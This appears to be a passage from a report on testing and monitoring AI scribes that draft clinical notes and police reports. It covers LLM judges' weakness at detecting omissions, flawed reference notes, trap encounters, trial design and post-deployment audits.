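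The margin of error is often large. For the 115 notes reviewed under the strict panel, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20.5% to 36.6%, a range too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates are ten points apart.

### Why automatic checkers miss omissions

Hospitals can't pay clinicians to check every note against its recording, so LLM judges will do much of this work. The same team's companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), examines whether such judges notice what a note leaves out.

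The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy that omits, adds or alters one detail. They tested eight judge designs that combined three choices: whether to look for missing content as well as unsupported content, whether to answer yes or no or give a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the clean note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

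The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. They would be less useful in a hospital than even 0.63 suggests, because a hospital has only one version of each note. When the best design judged single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

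The judge has more trouble catching omissions than inventions because it can check the transcript for an invented examination, but a draft that leaves out an allergy contains no statement about it to check. Rewording the instructions didn't solve this. People may not have the same weakness, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

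What helped was turning the search for something missing into a series of lookups. The judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note. The researchers did this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing, grading and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
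| One prompt that does the listing and checking | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

The step-by-step method flags a note only if a critical fact is missing. This works better than averaging the checks into a coverage score, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller set of pairs, the averaged score caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

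Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always miss a fact that is left out of its main place in the note but mentioned elsewhere. The step-by-step method caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught 4. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so the omission still matters. If "swollen knee" is missing from the examination but appears in the assessment, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone examined the knee. A checker for source separation should therefore look for each fact in the section where it belongs, a fix that the researchers suggest but have not tested.

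The false-alarm rates also come from artificially clean notes. In a set of 261 real scribe notes, the step-by-step method flagged 22.4% of the notes where the audit had verified no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags were probably right, because the audit was strict and missed some errors. A hospital would still have to set a threshold using its own notes.

Gap markers may help here. The study cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which language models were much better at detecting deleted text when placeholders showed where it had been. An outside checker can't add placeholders because it doesn't know where text is missing. A drafting assistant can supply some by marking its own gaps, but it won't mark a fact it dropped without noticing.

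### Errors in the answer key

Testers often score a generated note by comparing it with one that a clinician wrote. This is risky because the clinician's note can also differ from what was said in the visit. In the companion study, researchers checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts, and every note had at least one discrepancy serious enough to affect the patient's understanding or care. The UK notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the US notes 7.1.

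More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others were tentative statements made definite, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a firm diagnosis.

The 100% figure needs some caution, because a single AI auditor applied a strict standard and the UK notes are short by design. But a second team, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), found much the same thing with human reviewers. In their paper, *Objectify, Don't Delete*, clinicians checked every sentence of 40 notes from the US collection. All 40 left out at least one fact they should have included, and 32 contained at least one hallucinated sentence. One note described a tender left wrist in a patient who had come in about pain in the right arm.

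Scoring against reference notes like these would penalise the behaviour the test is meant to reward. If the reference states a bruise as certain, an assistant that keeps the doctor's "I think" scores lower than one that drops it. An assistant also loses marks for including a true fact that the clinician left out.

It's better to build the key from the recording. The companion study's software did this and recovered 646 of 650 facts that the researchers had listed by hand for consultations they wrote themselves. But it listed 42.4 required facts per consultation, compared with the researchers' 24.1, and a key that long would make a sensibly brief note look full of omissions. The researchers had to sort the list into essential facts and background before using it.

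If the encounter was staged, the tester can check the script for anything the recording missed, such as a smell. After a real encounter, the tester has to ask the signer about it immediately, before the signer sees a draft.

Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. When a second clinician rechecked 10 of Gupta and colleagues' notes, chance-corrected agreement on individual items was 0.61 for omissions and 0.41 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. The first reviewers had marked 44 sentences as hallucinated. The total rose to 102 after the team reviewed every case where those reviewers and its LLM judge disagreed. The person settling these cases could see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased the total.

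### Turning complaints into checks

A test also needs to cover the errors that bother users. Gupta and colleagues, who work for the scribe vendor Suki, started with a year of user feedback from one site, which consisted of 10,801 rated notes with 3,496 comments. Many complaints could refer to several different errors. For example, "Content is in the wrong section" could mean a plan in the history, a symptom in the examination findings or a test result in either.

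An earlier method discarded complaints that an LLM judge couldn't reliably assess with a yes or no. Gupta and colleagues instead split them into narrower questions, such as whether the examination section contains a symptom that the patient described. This is useful for source separation because each question covers one way a document can obscure where a statement came from.

To test the checks, the team planted eleven kinds of defect in the 40 US reference notes, one at a time. The median check found 95% of its defects. Standard scores based on similarity to the original note changed by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they would hardly change if a draft included an invented normal examination finding.

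When given the broad complaint as a single question, the same judge found all 126 misplaced passages but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. Each narrow check flagged between 2% and 26% of them.

Much of that advantage came from better prompts. When the team gave both versions equally detailed instructions, the narrow checks on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a false-alarm rate of 18%, compared with 38% for the broad question. But a note fails if any check flags it, and together the narrow checks flagged 47% of the unaltered notes. The broad question is therefore better for screening whole notes, though the narrow checks are better at showing a signer what to fix.

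The planted defects were also easier to find than real ones. The checks for misplaced text found only 13% of the cases that clinicians had marked, and only 24% of their flags were right. The check for invented examination findings found every planted case when run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version of it found none with two other models. A developer who changes the model behind a check therefore has to retest it.

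Gupta and colleagues advise counting defects per opportunity, such as unsupported sentences out of all sentences, and their data support this. Their judges flagged at least one possible hallucination in 86% of 1,446 notes from ordinary use and at least one omission in 97%, so a pass-or-fail test would give nearly all the notes the same result. Def

ects per opportunity fell as users' ratings rose, but the correlation was weak (−0.15), and even top-rated notes left out about 21% of the facts discussed. Complaints can suggest what to check, but they are a poor measure of safety because users can complain only about errors they notice.

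### A test plan

The least expensive stage of testing uses mock encounters that contain traps. Each trap should make it easy for the assistant to fill a gap or drop a source. The set should also include ordinary observations that need no marker.

| Encounter | Correct draft | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone consultation with no examination | "Not examined (telephone)" | Examination findings |
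| Noise covers the patient's name | "[name inaudible]" | An invented name |
| The doctor suggests a splint, then takes it back | The final treatment only | The splint recorded as applied |
| The patient still has to book a test | A request for a test | A completed test |
| A suspect says "yeah" while an officer is still explaining the accusation | No admission | An admission |
| The doctor describes a swollen knee while examining it | A plain examination finding | A marker or an added hedge |
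| The officer says aloud that he smells alcohol | A plain observation | A marker or an added hedge |

The last two rows measure over-marking. Without them, an assistant could pass by doubting everything.

Testers should play the encounters as audio through the whole product, with some background noise, and keep the scripts from the vendor. They also need many versions of each trap, because an assistant that invents no findings in 30 telephone calls could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes around 300 calls with no invented findings.

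Next, people who know the work should judge the drafts, with clinicians reviewing notes and officers reviewing police reports. Two reviewers should mark each statement independently, without knowing which product wrote it or what any LLM judge decided, and the tester should publish how often they agree. The sample should include correct statements, because reviewers who see only suspected errors may get used to confirming every one. The three-scribe audit could not rule out that possibility.

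The most important stage is a trial with real signers, which Fox and colleagues' audit did not include. A department or clinic could randomly assign encounters to two versions of the same assistant, one writing ordinary drafts and the other marking inferences and gaps. In a third group, signers would write without AI, which would show whether to buy the product at all. Auditors would then compare each signed document with its answer key and send any errors back to the signer for correction.

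The main outcome should be the number of errors left in the signed document. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review that removes errors may still do little to improve a broad quality score. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians edited notes drafted by an experimental medical AI and consistently corrected its invented details, yet independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care measures.

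Broad scores can even favour the less accurate notes. When Memon and colleagues compared 18 pairs of notes, the scribe's notes scored higher overall than the clinicians' (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), mostly because they were thorough and well organised. On accuracy they scored slightly lower, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be chance, but the total score would have hidden it either way.

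The second outcome is time, which the trial should compare for the same signers with and without markers. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments spent 22 fewer seconds actively editing each AI-assisted note when all notes were compared. But there was no significant difference among the 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI. The comparison of all notes may have mixed the effect of the software with differences between the clinicians who chose to use it and those who didn't.

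The third outcome is over-marking, along with the number of unnecessary questions. A version that halves the errors but doubles the questions might do well for a few weeks, until signers start clicking through the questions without reading them. The trial should run long enough to detect this.

The test also needs a large sample. If 20% of signed documents contain an error with ordinary drafts, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 12% with marked drafts, it needs about 325 documents in each group. It will actually need more than that, because documents by the same signer resemble one another. A small pilot can't show that markers work, though it can find embarrassing failures.

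### What to monitor after deployment

Edit rate is a poor measure of a draft's accuracy, though many organisations will be tempted to use it because the software can record it automatically. The rate is zero when a draft is perfect, but also when the signer hasn't read it. The amount of editing also doesn't show how serious the errors were, since changing the single word "reports" to "denies" can reverse a patient's history, while much heavier edits may concern only style or billing.

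Many edits also add things that the assistant could not have known. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 encounters documented with an ambient scribe and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor may have added a finding from an examination that they didn't describe aloud. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. A high edit rate in that department would mostly reflect what the scribe had left out or never heard.

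This also matters for training. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered simulated edits, the models produced more unsupported content. When they used only edits that the source record supported and that weren't just personal style, they kept much of the benefit and largely avoided the problem.

Sorting the edits by hand is of limited help. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits from 200 notes. Of these edits, 40.0% involved orders and tests, 30.3% involved symptoms, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. The low figure might mean that drafts rarely make tentative statements sound certain, or that clinicians seldom notice when they do. It isn't possible to tell which from the edits alone. The coders' agreement was also only moderate, at 0.57 after correcting for chance.

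Edit rate is useful only as a warning that a signer's habits have changed. In the California pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, and that the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. That range is too wide for comparisons between doctors to be useful. But if a doctor who usually changes 15% of the words drops to 1% over three months, somebody should check a few of those notes against their recordings.

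As the main safeguard, auditors should regularly compare a random sample of signed documents, including unedited ones, with the source record, using the four measures and the omission count. The organisation has to keep the recordings long enough for this. Between audits, it can ask signers to rate an occasional draft. Taylor and colleagues' form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, though it will catch only what the signer notices.

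Corrections made after signing are also worth tracking, as are signers' responses to each kind of gap marker. If officers answer "not relevant" to the same question nine times out of ten, the assistant should stop asking it. If they suddenly start giving that answer to every question, they have probably stopped reading the questions.

The organisation should rerun the trap encounters after every update to the assistant, and on a fixed schedule between updates. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so a changed result on the traps may be a hospital's first sign that its scribe has changed.
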